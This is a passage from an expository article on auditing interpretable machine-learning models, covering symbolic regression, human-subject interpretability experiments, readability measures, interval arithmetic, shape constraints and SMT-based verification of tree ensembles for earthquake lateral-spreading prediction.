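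Very cold patients with a very slow pulse are rare, and the formula still had a balanced accuracy of 0.91, the average of its success rates on high-risk and other patients. The paper acknowledges that its models miss "some corner cases". An auditor could find this case by reading the scoring table row by row. Without a table, nothing in the formula would prompt them to consider hypothermia.

### Asthma and pneumonia

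The best-known fault found by reading a learned model is older than either project. In the 1990s, researchers in the United States trained several kinds of model on hospital records to predict which patients with pneumonia would die. The aim was to admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. A neural network was the most accurate, but a method that learned readable rules produced a rule that asthma lowers the risk of death.

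Doctors knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, so they looked for an explanation. Hospitals had usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. The rule that asthma lowers the risk of death therefore described the records correctly. But a hospital that used it to decide whom to send home would have denied asthmatic patients the intensive care that had lowered their death rate.

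The researchers decided not to use the neural network on patients. They could have dealt with the asthma pattern because they knew about it, but they had no way to tell what other patterns of the same sort the network had learned.

In 2015, Rich Caruana and colleagues returned to the problem with a generalised additive model, which adds up a separate contribution from each variable and from some pairs of variables. A doctor can view each contribution as a graph. The asthma effect was again visible, and because it was a separate term, an expert could remove or redraw it.

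This case is good evidence that reading a model can reveal a dangerous pattern that accuracy tests miss. Testing it on more records from the same hospitals would not have revealed the pattern, because the asthmatic patients in those records had received the same intensive care. But the case is not evidence about genetic programming, because the additive model was not evolved and was a collection of graphs rather than a short formula. The Explainable Boosting Machine that did so well in the 2025 comparison belongs to the same family.

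### What reading leaves hidden

The asthma rule stood out because it lowered the predicted risk, whereas doctors expected asthma to raise it. If intensive care had been a little less effective, the model might have learned that asthma raises the risk slightly. A reader would then have had little reason to object, because the effect would have been in the right direction, though far too small. Reading the model also could not have revealed the cause, because its inputs did not include the treatment patients received after admission.

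Errors in the data can be just as hard to see. If a hospital's blood pressure monitors all read 5 mmHg too high, the threshold a search learns will also be about 5 mmHg too high, but it will probably still look sensible.

A reader can easily mistake a pattern in the data for a fact about the world. *ECSEL* (Lumadjeng, Birbil and Acar, 2026) used gradient-based optimisation instead of evolution to fit a fraud-detection formula to 6.3 million mobile-money transactions generated by a simulator called PaySim. The formula's main term contains the balance of the paying account raised to the power 1.42. *ECSEL* concludes that fraudsters prefer rich accounts because the larger payoff justifies more effort and risk, but the formula can't show whether the pattern reflects the behaviour of criminals or the choices of the people who programmed the simulator.

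The exponent is also easy to misread because the method first rescales its inputs, for example to a range from 1 to 10. On that scale, an account with 1% of the largest balance has a value of 1.09, and an account with twice as much money has 1.18. With a power of 1.42, doubling the balance therefore raises the term by only about 12%, whereas without rescaling it would multiply the term by about 2.7. Deng and colleagues avoid this problem by converting their thresholds back to clinical units.

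Interactions between terms are the hardest part of a formula to read. The fraud formula has two terms, each with many variables, and the marker for a cash-out appears in both. On its own, the first term raises the fraud score for a cash-out, and Lumadjeng and colleagues interpret it as a filter that lets the system flag cash-outs. But the second term lowers the score for a cash-out, and lowers it more when the balance is larger.

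If the scale runs from 1 to 10 and every other input is at its minimum, the two effects cancel when the balance is about 5% of the way from the lowest to the highest in the data. Above that point, marking a transaction as a cash-out makes it look less suspicious, which is the opposite of what the first term suggests. This range includes the rich accounts that fraudsters supposedly prefer. The printed formula contains everything needed to work this out, but readers would have to calculate both terms over a range of balances, which few would do while reading.

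## Do people notice a model's mistakes when they can see how it works?

If an audit depends on readers doing this much arithmetic, we need evidence that they will do it and that it helps. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran four experiments with 3,800 participants to find out what changes when people can see how a model works. They preregistered their hypotheses, recording them before collecting the data.

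The participants, recruits from the online marketplace Mechanical Turk, estimated what apartments in one part of New York had sold for. Most had help from a model, and the simpler of the two models was this formula:

price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

The smaller model has nine nodes, one fewer than the finished formula in the PySR demonstration. The larger model kept its terms and added six more inputs, such as the distance to the subway. Some participants saw the model's coefficients (the "clear" version), and others saw only its inputs and prediction (the "hidden" version). Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment, and the two models gave the same rounded prediction for almost all of them. Any difference in participants' behaviour therefore had to come from how the researchers presented the model.

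After practising on ten apartments, the participants saw twelve new ones. For each, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its actual prediction, and then estimated the price themselves.

The last two apartments exposed a fault in the formula, which adds $350,000 for every bathroom no matter how few bedrooms the apartment has. One was real and had one bedroom and two bathrooms. It had sold for $649,000, but the two-input model predicted $1.19 million. The other was invented and had one bedroom and three bathrooms, and the model predicted a price of about $1.5 million.

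### What the participants did

The effect sizes below are in standard deviations, calculated from the published test statistics and group sizes. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.8 a large one.

| Comparison | Experiment 1 (1,250 people) | Experiment 2 (750) | Experiment 3 (1,000) | Experiment 4 (800) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing the model's prediction: clear two-input model against the other three versions | 0.88 better | 0.98 better | not measured | not measured |
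| Following the model on ordinary apartments: clear two-input against hidden eight-input | no significant difference (0.06) | no significant difference (0.06) | no significant difference (0.09) | not tested |
| Correcting the price of the three-bathroom apartment: clear against hidden | 0.19 worse | 0.34 worse | no significant difference (0.01) | 0.37 worse |

People who saw the short formula understood it. In the first experiment, the average member of that group guessed the model's predictions better than about 80% of the people in the other groups. But they were no more inclined than the others to follow the model on ordinary apartments, where following it would have helped because the model was more accurate than they were.

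When the model made a large mistake, seeing its formula made people worse at correcting it. In the first experiment, people who could see the formula stayed about $37,000 closer to the model's mistaken price of $1.5 million than people who couldn't, which is a small effect. It reappeared when the researchers divided all the prices by ten to match typical American homes, with a gap of about $6,700 on an apartment priced at $150,000.

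The results for the two-bathroom apartment are less consistent. In the first two experiments, people with a clear model did not stay significantly closer to its prediction, although their final estimates were further from the true price. On this apartment, people with no model did better than those with any version of the model.

### Why seeing the formula could make things worse

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest two causes. One is information overload, where a screen full of coefficients distracts people from the odd fact that a one-bedroom apartment has three bathrooms. The other is anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number already in view. Participants made their final estimate with their guess of the model's prediction still on the screen. Those who could see the formula had guessed the prediction correctly, so the price on their screen was far too high. Those who couldn't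 see it often assumed that the model would allow for the strange layout, so they had guessed lower.

In the third experiment, participants instead priced all the apartments on their own first, then were introduced to the model and revised their estimates. Seeing the formula no longer did harm, perhaps because people had already noticed the odd layouts, or because they anchored on their own first estimates.

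In the fourth experiment, participants didn't have to guess the model's prediction, so they had no guess to anchor on. Seeing the formula still made them worse at correcting the model's mistakes, so anchoring on the guess cannot be the whole explanation. The researchers also tested a remedy, showing half the participants a red message that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Without the message, people who saw the formula did worse than those who didn't, by 0.37 standard deviations on the three-bathroom apartment and 0.35 on an even stranger 350-square-foot one. With the message, the gap fell to zero on the first apartment and 0.16 on the second. The 0.16 gap was not statistically significant, but the experiment was too small to rule out a harm of that size.

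This result is consistent with the overload explanation but doesn't prove it. The message told people exactly what to look at, so it would probably have helped no matter why they had missed it.

The remedy may also be hard to use outside the experiment. The researchers knew which apartments were unusual because they had chosen them. In a hospital or power plant, software would have to find the unusual cases, and checking each input against its normal range would not be enough. An apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms is unusual even if each number is normal by itself. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues propose training a second model to detect such cases, but an auditor would then have to examine that model too.

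### Would specialists do better?

The participants in these experiments were lay people paid a flat fee of $1.00 to $2.50 to price apartments. They were not asked to look for faults in a formula, so the experiments were not audits. The researchers warn that experts, or people working with other kinds of model, might behave differently.

The researchers' own work supports that warning. They could easily see from the coefficients that the formula would overvalue extra bathrooms, and they used this to design the trap. They say this would have been harder with a hidden model. But they were specialists who had fitted the formula themselves, and nobody gave the same task to a second team without access to the coefficients.

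An auditor looks for inputs on which a rule gives bad answers, while a user, such as a nurse or plant operator, must decide whether to believe one prediction. The apartment experiments tested the user's task, so a visible formula may still help auditors. A hospital could give the formula to its auditors and show nurses only the prediction, with the formula a click away. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest hiding a model's workings in this way until the user asks for them.

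Studies of specialists give some reason for caution. Kaur and colleagues watched data scientists use two popular interpretability tools and found that they trusted the tools too much and misused them. One of the tools displays generalised additive models, the kind of model that revealed the asthma pattern. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues (2023) asked 457 hospital clinicians to diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure from written cases. Predictions from a deliberately biased model lowered the clinicians' accuracy by about 11 percentage points. When explanations accompanied the predictions, accuracy still fell by about 9 points, and the improvement was not statistically significant. However, the explanations were highlighted areas on chest X-rays, which reveal much less about a model than its complete formula would, and the clinicians were using the model to make diagnoses rather than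 auditing it.

None of these studies directly tested the claim about audits. To do so, researchers would plant known faults in formulas and in neural networks of similar accuracy, give qualified auditors several days and their usual tools, and count the faults the auditors found and the false alarms they raised.

### A competition with an expert judge

*SRBench++*, by De Franca, Virgolin and colleagues, describes a 2022 symbolic regression competition whose organisers asked a specialist to judge the formulas. Thirteen teams entered and one withdrew. To qualify, the programs had to beat ordinary linear regression on 20 public data sets, and two failed.

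The synthetic track used data from known formulas, so the organisers could check whether a program had found the right one. It had five tasks:

| Task | Set-up | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Recover an exact formula | Four formulas of increasing difficulty | Four programs found exact matches, but only for the two easier formulas |
| Ignore irrelevant inputs | 20 inputs, half of them random numbers | No program found the right formula without irrelevant inputs |
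| Resist noisy shortcuts | Extra inputs that were noisy copies of the formula's own terms | Some programs succeeded at the easy and medium levels, none at the hard level |
| Extrapolate | Training on x from −15 to 15, testing from 15 to 40 | Most programs did badly even at the easiest level |
| Cope with noise | Training on noisy data, testing on clean data | Five programs stayed fairly accurate at every noise level |

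A program called QLattice came first in this track with a score of 6.23, according to the results page of SRBench, the benchmark project behind the competition. PySR came second with 5.26, and uDSR, which combines genetic programming with a neural network, came third with 4.67. The differences among the top five were not statistically significant.

The extrapolation task used the function erf(0.22x) + 0.17·sin(5.5x). The first term is an S-shaped curve that levels off at 1, and the second is a small, fast wave. Outside the training range, many formulas had a negative R², which means they predicted worse than always guessing the average of the test data.

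This measure penalises even moderate errors heavily here, because beyond x = 15 the true function only ripples slightly around 1. A formula that stayed at 1 would score about zero, and one that settled at 1.5 would score about −17, so some of the worst scores may reflect moderate errors. Even so, QLattice's selected formula reproduced the curve but not the wave, and uDSR's matched part of the training range but was very different from the true function outside it. Being short did not guarantee that a formula would behave sensibly on unfamiliar inputs. The task did not include ordinary neural networks, so it doesn't show whether they would have done better or worse.

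### What the expert was asked

For the real-world track, the programs forecast COVID-19 cases, hospital admissions and deaths in New York State two weeks ahead, using data from August 2020 to April 2022. Each program ran ten times, and the organisers kept the run that was most accurate on the test data, so the accuracy looks better than it would be on new data. An infectious disease expert, Dr Majumder, then rated her agreement with the statement "I trust this model" from 1 to 5.

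The final score was the harmonic mean of accuracy, simplicity and trust, so one low value pulled it down sharply. uDSR won with 5.75, ahead of QLattice with 5.21. One of uDSR's formulas, for deaths, was a fairly simple linear model with a single interaction between inputs. De Franca and colleagues call the formula plausible.

The published scores don't show whether the expert preferred accurate formulas or short ones, because her ratings appear only as part of the combined score. According to an earlier paper on the competition, *Interpretable Symbolic Regression for Data Science* (de Franca, Virgolin and colleagues, 2023), the organisers put the full results in a public archive. But even separate ratings would be hard to interpret, because the rating screen displayed each formula's accuracy and simplicity scores and the name of the program that produced it. A high rating for an accurate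 formula could reflect the displayed accuracy score rather than her own view of the formula.

The expert read the formula only when it was of a reasonable size. Otherwise she had to rely on the graphs and the accuracy score, which are also available for a neural network. De Franca and colleagues point out that she first had to decide what "interpretable" meant to her, and that comparing formulas in pairs would have been fairer but far slower. With eight programs, she would have had to compare 28 pairs for each of the three forecasts. The track provides one person's impression of trustworthiness, and nobody planted faults to see whether she would find them.

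### Why length is a poor measure of readability

The competition measured simplicity by the number of nodes left after automatic simplification. De Franca and colleagues show the weakness of this measure by comparing the nested expression f(g(h(x))), which has four nodes, with f(x) + h(x)·g(x), which has eight. If the functions are, for example, a sine, a logarithm and a square root, most readers will find the longer expression easier because they can work out each part separately. Similarly, in experiments with sets of if–then rules, intermediate concepts made a model harder for lay readers to follow than extra length did.

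A formula can also be short because its inputs are doing the work. At the hard level of the shortcut task, the best answer came from PySR:

x₁₀ + 1.53·x₂·x₃ + 1.23·x₄² + x₆ + x₉

This formula has 17 nodes, about half as many as the true one. But x₆, x₉ and x₁₀ are noisy copies of three of the true formula's terms, and together those terms involve all five original inputs, x₁ to x₅. A reader would wrongly conclude that x₁ and x₅ play no part. A clinical formula could hide just as much if one of its inputs were a risk score from another program.

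The same function can also take several forms, which make different facts easy to see. The program Bingo returned the first of these, and the second is what it becomes when multiplied out:

```
0.4 × (x1 + 6.25) × (x2 − 3.75) + 10.37
0.4·x1·x2 − 1.5·x1 + 2.5·x2 + 0.995
```

The first form has 11 nodes and the second has 15. An auditor may want both, because they make different facts easy to see. A reader of the first can see at once that raising x₁ lowers the output whenever x₂ is below 3.75, which would be the important fact if x₁ were the load on a bearing and the output its risk of failure. The second makes it easier to see that the output is about 1 when both inputs are zero.

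Redundant terms are a further problem, and software can't always remove them. For a formula whose true denominator was 0.2·(x₁² + x₂²) + 1, the program Operon returned this instead:

(0.2·x₁² + 1) × √(0.19·x₂² / (0.2·x₁² + 1) + 1) × √(0.21·x₂² / (0.2·x₁² + 1) + 1)

If 0.19 and 0.21 were both 0.2, the two square roots would multiply into a simple term and the expression would reduce to the true denominator. Because the numbers differ slightly, this simplification isn't algebraically valid. Rounding both to 0.2 would change the prediction by at most about 0.13% for any inputs, so an engineer could reasonably accept it. But someone has to calculate that limit, and the plant then has to run the simplified version or keep the calculation with the audit.

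The square roots probably come from a safeguard against dividing by zero. Many programs replace a/b with an expression such as a/√(1 + b²), which is defined for every input. This prevents the kind of fault that silenced the repaired glucose alarm, but makes the formula harder to read.

Fabrício de Franca and Gabriel Kronberger (2023) tried a more powerful simplification method called equality saturation. Ordinary simplifiers apply one rule after another and can get stuck, while equality saturation keeps all the equivalent forms it has found and picks the best at the end. It removed surplus constants much more reliably than SymPy, the standard algebra program that the competition used. Even a simplification that looks correct needs care in safety work, since replacing x/x with 1 changes what happens when x is zero.

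### Measuring readability by asking people

Marco Virgolin, one of the competition's organisers, had earlier tried to replace length with a measure based on human answers. In 2020, he and his colleagues asked people in a survey to work out a formula's output, or to say how the output would change when one input changed. They then fitted a simple scoring rule to the results. The rule deducts 0.2 points for each node and 0.5 for each operation. It deducts another 3.4 for each operation beyond basic arithmetic, such as a sine, and a further 4.5 when such operations are nested directly inside one another. By this rule, the eight-node pattern above is more readable than the four-node one.

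When Virgolin and colleagues used the score instead of length to guide genetic programming, the resulting formulas were at least as accurate for a given trade-off between accuracy and readability. In a later study with 61 participants, they let each person steer the search by choosing the less complex of two formulas. The learned preferences could differ greatly between people, so a single score may not suit every auditor.

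The survey measured whether people could calculate with a formula. In the apartment experiments, the group that did this best was no better at catching the model's large mistakes, and was usually worse. A high readability score is therefore weak evidence that a reader will notice a dangerous prediction. Researchers would have to ask people to find faults in order to measure that.

### When a language model explains the formula

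If a formula is too long to read, a developer can ask a language model to describe it. EvoSpeak, a system from 2025, does this for evolved rules that decide which job a factory machine should do next. The best rules are often long and complicated, so EvoSpeak's language model explains them briefly in plain language. It also uses what it has learned from good rules to suggest starting points for new searches.

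The explanation needs to be checked as well as the formula. In the task with irrelevant inputs, PySR's best formula was 7.1·x₁ + x₂·x₃ + 0.27·x₆²·x₇. Suppose a language model summarised it by saying that the output rises with x₃. This would be false whenever x₂ is negative, because increasing x₃ then lowers the output. Rudin's objection to explanations of black boxes applies to such a summary too, but an auditor who has the formula can settle whether the summary is accurate by looking for inputs that contradict each sentence.

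A summary can also accurately describe a bad formula. In that task, x₂ and x₆ were columns of random numbers, so an accurate description of how they affect the output would describe a mistake. If the columns had names such as "staffing level", a language model could easily supply a convincing reason for including them. The auditor therefore has to check the formula against the safety requirements and the summary against the formula. If there is time for only one check, it should be the first, because the formula makes the predictions.

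## Which safety properties can be proved of a formula?

Only a proof that a safety property holds covers every input in the permitted range. An auditor can test a thousand inputs without finding a violation, and the next input might still cause one.

One line of algebra was enough to prove that the turbine formula's predicted risk never falls as load rises from 50% to 100%. Longer formulas need an automated proof method.

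### Computing with ranges

The simplest such method is interval arithmetic, which computes with ranges instead of numbers. If x is between 1 and 2 and y is between 10 and 20, then x + y is between 11 and 22, and x − y is between −19 and −8. Every operator has a rule like this. Software applies the rules from the leaves of the expression tree up to the root, which gives lower and upper bounds on the formula's output that hold for every permitted input.

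Suppose that a search learned this formula from data in which x was between 5 and 10:

f(x) = 2 + 3/(x − 4.2)

In the training range, x − 4.2 is between 0.8 and 5.8, so the fraction is between about 0.52 and 3.75, and the output is between about 2.52 and 5.75. This proves that the output stays below 6 throughout that range.

If the plant also permits values of x from 4 to 5, the denominator ranges from −0.2 to 0.8. This range includes zero, so the method flags a possible division by zero. The warning is justified, because lowering x from 4.3 to 4.1 takes the output from 32, far above its usual values, to −28, far below them. Testing the formula on data from the training range could not reveal this jump.

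The result depends on how the range is chosen. Maarten Keijzer, who introduced interval arithmetic to symbolic regression in 2003, used it to reject formulas that are undefined somewhere in the data's range. The formula above would pass that check, because the data start at 5. *Shape-constrained Symbolic Regression* (Kronberger, de Franca and colleagues, 2021) instead takes the range from prior knowledge of the system. An engineer who knows that x can fall to 4 would then catch the fault.

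The method also works for properties about whether a formula's output rises or falls. Software first derives a formula for the slope and then bounds it. For the turbine formula, the slope bounds are 0 to 0.02 for loads of 50% to 100%, which confirms the earlier result. For loads of 0 to 100%, the bounds are −0.02 to 0.02, which neither prove nor disprove the property, although it fails at low loads.

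### When the bounds are too wide

Interval arithmetic treats each appearance of a variable as if it could vary independently. The expression x − x is always 0, but for x between 4 and 5 the method returns a range from −1 to 1, as if the first x could be 4 while the second is 5. Because this treatment can only widen the range, bounds that satisfy a requirement prove that the formula meets it, but a violation may be a false alarm.

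Splitting the range makes the bounds tighter. If the software handles 4 to 4.5 and 4.5 to 5 separately, the result for x − x shrinks to between −0.5 and 0.5, and with ten pieces it shrinks to between −0.1 and 0.1. It never reaches exactly 0, but a safety property usually leaves some room. Take the expression x·(10 − x) for x between 4 and 6, and suppose that the output must stay below 28:

| Number of pieces | Bounds on the output | Is the output proved to be below 28? |
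|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 to 36 | No |
| 2 | 20 to 30 | No |
| 4 | 22 to 27.5 | Yes |

The true output is between 24 and 25. Splitting the input ranges takes a lot of computation when a formula has many inputs, since ten pieces for each of five inputs make 100,000 combinations. Software can reduce the work by splitting only the pieces that are still undecided.

Rewriting the formula can help more than splitting. The same expression equals 25 − (x − 5)², where x appears only once, so interval arithmetic gives the exact range, 24 to 25, without splitting.

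### Building the property into the search

A developer can also apply interval arithmetic during the search, so the finished formula already has the required property. Kronberger and colleagues call this shape-constrained symbolic regression. A shape constraint limits a formula's output or its slope, for example by requiring that the output stay between 0 and 1 or that friction never rise with temperature.

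Kronberger and colleagues added a constraint check to ordinary genetic programming, with and without numerical optimisation of the constants. For every candidate formula, their software derives the slopes that the constraints restrict, bounds them over the permitted range and compares the bounds with the constraints. A candidate that fails gets the worst possible fitness, the same as a formula that always predicts the average. The software calculates prediction error only for candidates that pass.

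They also adapted ITEA, an evolutionary program that builds formulas as weighted sums of simple terms, such as sin(x₁²·x₂). This version keeps formulas that meet the constraints in one population, selected for accuracy, and formulas that break them in another, selected for smaller violations. A formula that breaks a constraint can therefore survive long enough for a mutation to repair it.

The benchmark had 42 problems. Thirty-eight came from 19 known formulas in physics and engineering, such as the lift of an aircraft, each with and without noise in the data. The other four used real measurements: two of the friction of clutch-like plates, one of the stress in hot aluminium under compression, and one of the fuel efficiency of cars. The researchers derived the constraints for the first 38 problems from the known formulas, so those constraints were certainly correct. Each program ran 30 times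 per problem.

The researchers checked each finished formula and its slopes for violations at a million random points. Without constraints, none of the programs produced conforming formulas in every run. They succeeded repeatedly only on the easiest problems, where they rediscovered the true formula. Even a little noise made violations more likely. With constraints, most runs ended with a conforming formula.

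### What the constraints did to accuracy

On the whole, correct constraints made predictions worse, although Kronberger and colleagues had expected them to help by adding information that noisy data lack. The table gives the median test error on some of the problems as a percentage of the variance of the true values, so always predicting the average would score about 100.

| Problem | Genetic programming, unconstrained | Genetic programming, constrained | ITEA, unconstrained | ITEA, constrained |
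|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static friction | 7.22 | 9.98 | 4.46 | 11.83 |
| Dynamic friction | 8.28 | 12.53 | 4.35 | 35.90 |
| Stress in aluminium | 8.36 | 34.05 | numerical errors | 68.16 |
| Gravitational wave power, no noise | 14.55 | 18.71 | 2.26 | 21.31 |
| Gravitational wave power, with noise | 21.23 | 22.36 | 99.88 | 21.39 |
| An electrostatics formula, with noise | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.30 |

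Genetic programming was more accurate without constraints on 27 of the 42 problems in its ordinary form, and on 32 with optimised constants. ITEA was more accurate without constraints on 19. The last two rows show that constraints sometimes helped when the data were noisy, and on the aluminium data they prevented ITEA's formulas from failing numerically. The constraints also made genetic programming take about five times as long and ITEA about twice as long.

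The researchers could not establish why accuracy fell. The bounds from interval arithmetic may have been so wide that the search rejected good formulas, or rejecting formulas may have left too little variety in the population. They suggested splitting the ranges as a possible remedy but did not test it.

These errors were all measured on test points from the same region as the training data. Outside that region, the only evidence is graphs for the static friction data. Many unconstrained formulas predicted extreme values at temperatures near zero, much like the division example above. ITEA's unconstrained formulas were the most accurate of the evolved ones inside the training range, but their predicted friction rose slightly with pressure, which contradicted what the specialists knew. The constrained formulas gave sensible predictions outside the range, although a few were bad everywhere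 and some predicted the same friction for every input. These constant formulas satisfy any monotonicity constraint because their predictions never rise or fall.

The graphs show that the constrained formulas had a plausible shape, but not that their predictions were right. *Shape-constrained Symbolic Regression with NSGA-III* (Haider, 2022) measured errors outside the training data, but did not compare them with errors from an unconstrained search.

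The best constrained results came from a rival method that fits a single large polynomial under the same constraints, with an error of 1.77 on static friction. But a polynomial of degree eight in five inputs can have 1,287 terms, so the method's models had proven properties but were too long for anyone to read.

Some developers penalise formulas that violate constraints instead of rejecting them. *Incorporating Background Knowledge in Symbolic Regression using a Computer Algebra System* (2023) describes a search for formulas that obey thermodynamic laws, using PySR and one other program. Outright rejection severely hindered both programs because it removed intermediate formulas that could have led to better ones. Haider treats each constraint as a separate goal alongside accuracy. Whether the search uses penalties or separate goals, the finished formula may still break a constraint. *Comparing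 Shape-Constrained Regression Algorithms for Data Validation* (2022) points out that even strict rejection cannot guarantee that a search finds a conforming formula. An auditor should therefore ask for proof that the finished formula has the required properties, whatever constraints the search used.

### Searching for a counterexample

If interval arithmetic leaves a property undecided, an SMT solver may settle it. The user gives the solver the model, the permitted input range and the negation of the safety property. The solver either returns an input that breaks the property or proves that no such input exists.

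Kumar (2026), in *Formal verification of tree-based machine learning models for lateral spreading*, illustrates this with two small decision trees. Lateral spreading is the sideways movement of ground towards a riverbank or another open face after an earthquake liquefies the soil. The model adds one number from each tree and predicts spreading if the sum is above zero. Shaking is measured in g, the acceleration due to gravity:

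```
Tree 1
  groundwater less than 2.5 m deep:
      0.3 if shaking is below 0.42 g, otherwise 0.5
  groundwater deeper:
     −0.1 if shaking is below 0.42 g, otherwise 0.05

Tree 2
  0.2 if the open face is less than 1 km away, otherwise −0.3
```

Engineers require that the model never predict spreading where the groundwater is more than 5 m deep, because dry soil near the surface does not liquefy. The solver searches for an input with groundwater deeper than 5 m and a sum above zero. At that depth, the first tree can output only −0.1 or 0.05. If it outputs 0.05 and the second tree outputs 0.2, the sum is 0.25, which breaks the requirement. The solver returns such an input, for example groundwater at 5.5 m, an open face 0.5 km away and shaking of 0.45 g.

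An auditor can run the real model on a counterexample like this one to confirm the fault without relying on the solver. The counterexample also gives the developer a specific case to fix. In 2019, Iwo Błądek and Krzysztof Krawiec used counterexamples to guide genetic programming, adding each one to the training data so that later formulas had to handle it.

### Which questions have exact answers?

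A class of questions is decidable if some procedure always finishes and gives the right answer. Questions like the one about groundwater are decidable because a tree only compares inputs with fixed numbers and returns constants. However many trees a model adds together, they divide the input space into a finite number of boxes with a constant prediction in each. The solver can eliminate many boxes with a single comparison, so it doesn't have to check them one by one.

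Questions about formulas built from addition and multiplication are also decidable, as Alfred Tarski proved in the middle of the twentieth century, though the answers can take far too long to compute. Because sin(πx) is zero exactly when x is a whole number, formulas with sine can express questions about whole numbers, and no procedure can answer all of those. Nobody knows whether a general procedure exists for formulas with the exponential function.

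Solvers can still handle such formulas on a limited range if the user accepts a small tolerance, δ. Suppose that predicted risk must stay below 0.5 and δ is 0.001. If the solver reports no violation, the property holds. If it reports a violation, the risk reaches at least 0.499 somewhere, but it may never reach 0.5. The tolerance can therefore cause a false alarm but can't hide a violation. *SMLP* (Brauße, Khasidashvili and Korovin, 2024) presents a tool that uses this approach and that Intel has applied to the design of analogue hardware.

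A developer can influence which kind of answer an auditor gets by choosing the permitted operators. The logistic gates that Deng and colleagues added to their clinical formulas contain an exponential, so questions about them generally need a tolerance, while the if–else splits in Brush do not. A single logistic function at the end of a formula doesn't need one either, because it gives a probability above 50% exactly when its input is above zero, so the solver can check the input instead.

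### Earthquakes and broken rules

Kumar applied the solver to full-sized models trained on 7,291 sites from the 2011 earthquake in Christchurch, New Zealand. The ground had spread at about 42% of the sites. The models' four inputs were groundwater depth, distance to the nearest open face, ground slope and shaking strength.

One model used XGBoost, which adds up the outputs of small trees, in this case 100. Another was an Explainable Boosting Machine (EBM), which shows each input's effect as a graph. Kumar trained each with and without monotonicity constraints. The constraints covered groundwater, distance and shaking for XGBoost, and all four inputs for the EBM in the table.

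| Property | XGBoost | XGBoost, constrained | EBM | EBM, constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No spreading predicted where groundwater is deeper than 5 m | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Stronger shaking never lowers predicted risk | Fails | Holds | Fails | Holds |
| No spreading predicted beyond 2.5 km from an open face if shaking is below 0.35 g | Fails | Fails | Fails | Holds |
| The same, but only on ground with a slope below 0.1% | Fails | Fails | Fails | Holds |
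| Test accuracy | 82.5% | 69.3% | 80.1% | 67.2% |

Some of these failures matter much more than others. In the unconstrained XGBoost model, raising the shaking from 0.42 to 0.52 g could lower the predicted risk, which contradicts basic soil mechanics. The model also gave a 91% probability of spreading at a site with groundwater 5.65 m deep. The constrained EBM failed the groundwater property with a probability of 50.3% at a depth of 5.003 m, but might have passed with a slightly different limit.

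The property about distance gives the clearest comparison with ordinary testing. Kumar tested the unconstrained XGBoost model on a grid of 200 values for each input, or 1.6 billion points. The test took three minutes and found no violation. The solver found one in 0.19 seconds, in a region only 5 metres wide that lay just beyond the 2.5 km limit, between the grid points. A solver can therefore find faults that extensive testing misses, but a fault confined to such a thin strip, with a probability of 54%, is unlikely to be the model's most dangerous.

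Hsiao and colleagues, including Kumar, had already found one of the faults by reading an EBM's graph for shaking, which dipped where the risk should have risen. They replaced the dip with a rising curve, which lowered accuracy by about 10 percentage points. The violations that depend on several inputs at once would have been much harder to see in the graphs.

An explanation of a single prediction could also mislead. For the site with groundwater at 5.65 m, Kumar used SHAP, which divides a prediction among the inputs, and it ranked groundwater last of the four. An engineer would have seen a strong earthquake, a steep slope and a nearby open face ranked above it, and might have found the prediction reasonable.

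### Why did the constraints cost so much accuracy?

The constraints lowered accuracy by about 13 points for both types of model. That is a large loss, since always predicting "no spreading" would be right for about 58% of the sites. Kumar trained 33 variants, and none was both more than 80% accurate and fully compliant. But for most of these variants, compliance means only that risk rose with shaking in 120 sampled cases, because Kumar ran the solver on just a few representative models.

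One possible reason for the loss is that the four inputs don't describe the soil. If the parts of the city that shook hardest had firmer ground, stronger shaking would be associated with less spreading in the data, even though it makes spreading more likely at any given site. A physically correct constraint would then reduce accuracy on those records. Similarly, in the pneumonia research, forcing the model to treat asthma as a danger would have made it less accurate on the hospital's own patients but safer for new ones.

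A monotonicity constraint fixes the direction of an effect but not its size. Deeper groundwater may always lower the predicted risk, yet a nearby open face and strong shaking can still push the total above zero even with groundwater at 5 m. XGBoost can apply such a constraint only to an input's whole range, according to *Comparing Shape-Constrained Regression Algorithms for Data Validation*. It couldn't, for example, require a turbine's predicted risk to rise with load above 50% without requiring the same below 50%.

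A more readable model isn't always easier to prove things about. Nobody could follow 100 trees with 2,380 leaves in total, but the solver usually answered queries about them within a second, while one query about the more readable EBM took 22 minutes. Proving directly that the constrained XGBoost model's predicted risk never falls as shaking increases took eight minutes, because the solver had to compare two inputs at a time. Kumar cut this to 0.6 seconds by checking each tree separately, which is enough because if no tree's output falls as shaking increases, their sum can't fall either.

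Verification tools can also now handle larger models. In *Formal Verification of Input-Output Mappings of Tree Ensembles*, Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani (2019) found their method practical for ensembles of up to 25 trees on data with few inputs. Kumar reports that by 2026 a method by Varshney and colleagues could check ensembles of up to 800 trees for excessive sensitivity to input changes. Models with many inputs remain difficult to verify.

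Kumar used formal methods to find faults in hazard models that were otherwise fairly accurate. But the models were sums of trees, not evolved formulas, and he had trained them himself.

A proof also applies only to the version of the model the solver received. XGBoost stores a base value separately from its trees, and leaving it out would have shifted every prediction. XGBoost also rounds numbers in a way the solver does not. Kumar had to account for both the base value and the rounding, and confirmed every counterexample on the original model.

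### Proving a formula before fitting it

*SEVerA* (Banerjee, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reverses the usual order by proving the property before fitting the constants. A language model writes candidate formulas in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. Each candidate leaves its constants open but sets limits on them. The verifier accepts a candidate only if the property holds for all constants within those limits.

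In one task, the true function was √(1.23·x) for positive x. The program received noisy data and a requirement that the formula be at least x^0.8 for x between 0 and 1, and at least √x for larger x. The language model first proposed a straight line, a·x + b, with a and b between 0 and 1. The verifier rejected it, and it is easy to see why, since the line could be zero everywhere. Another candidate passed:

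a·x^d, with a between 1 and 1.5 and d between 0.5 and 0.8

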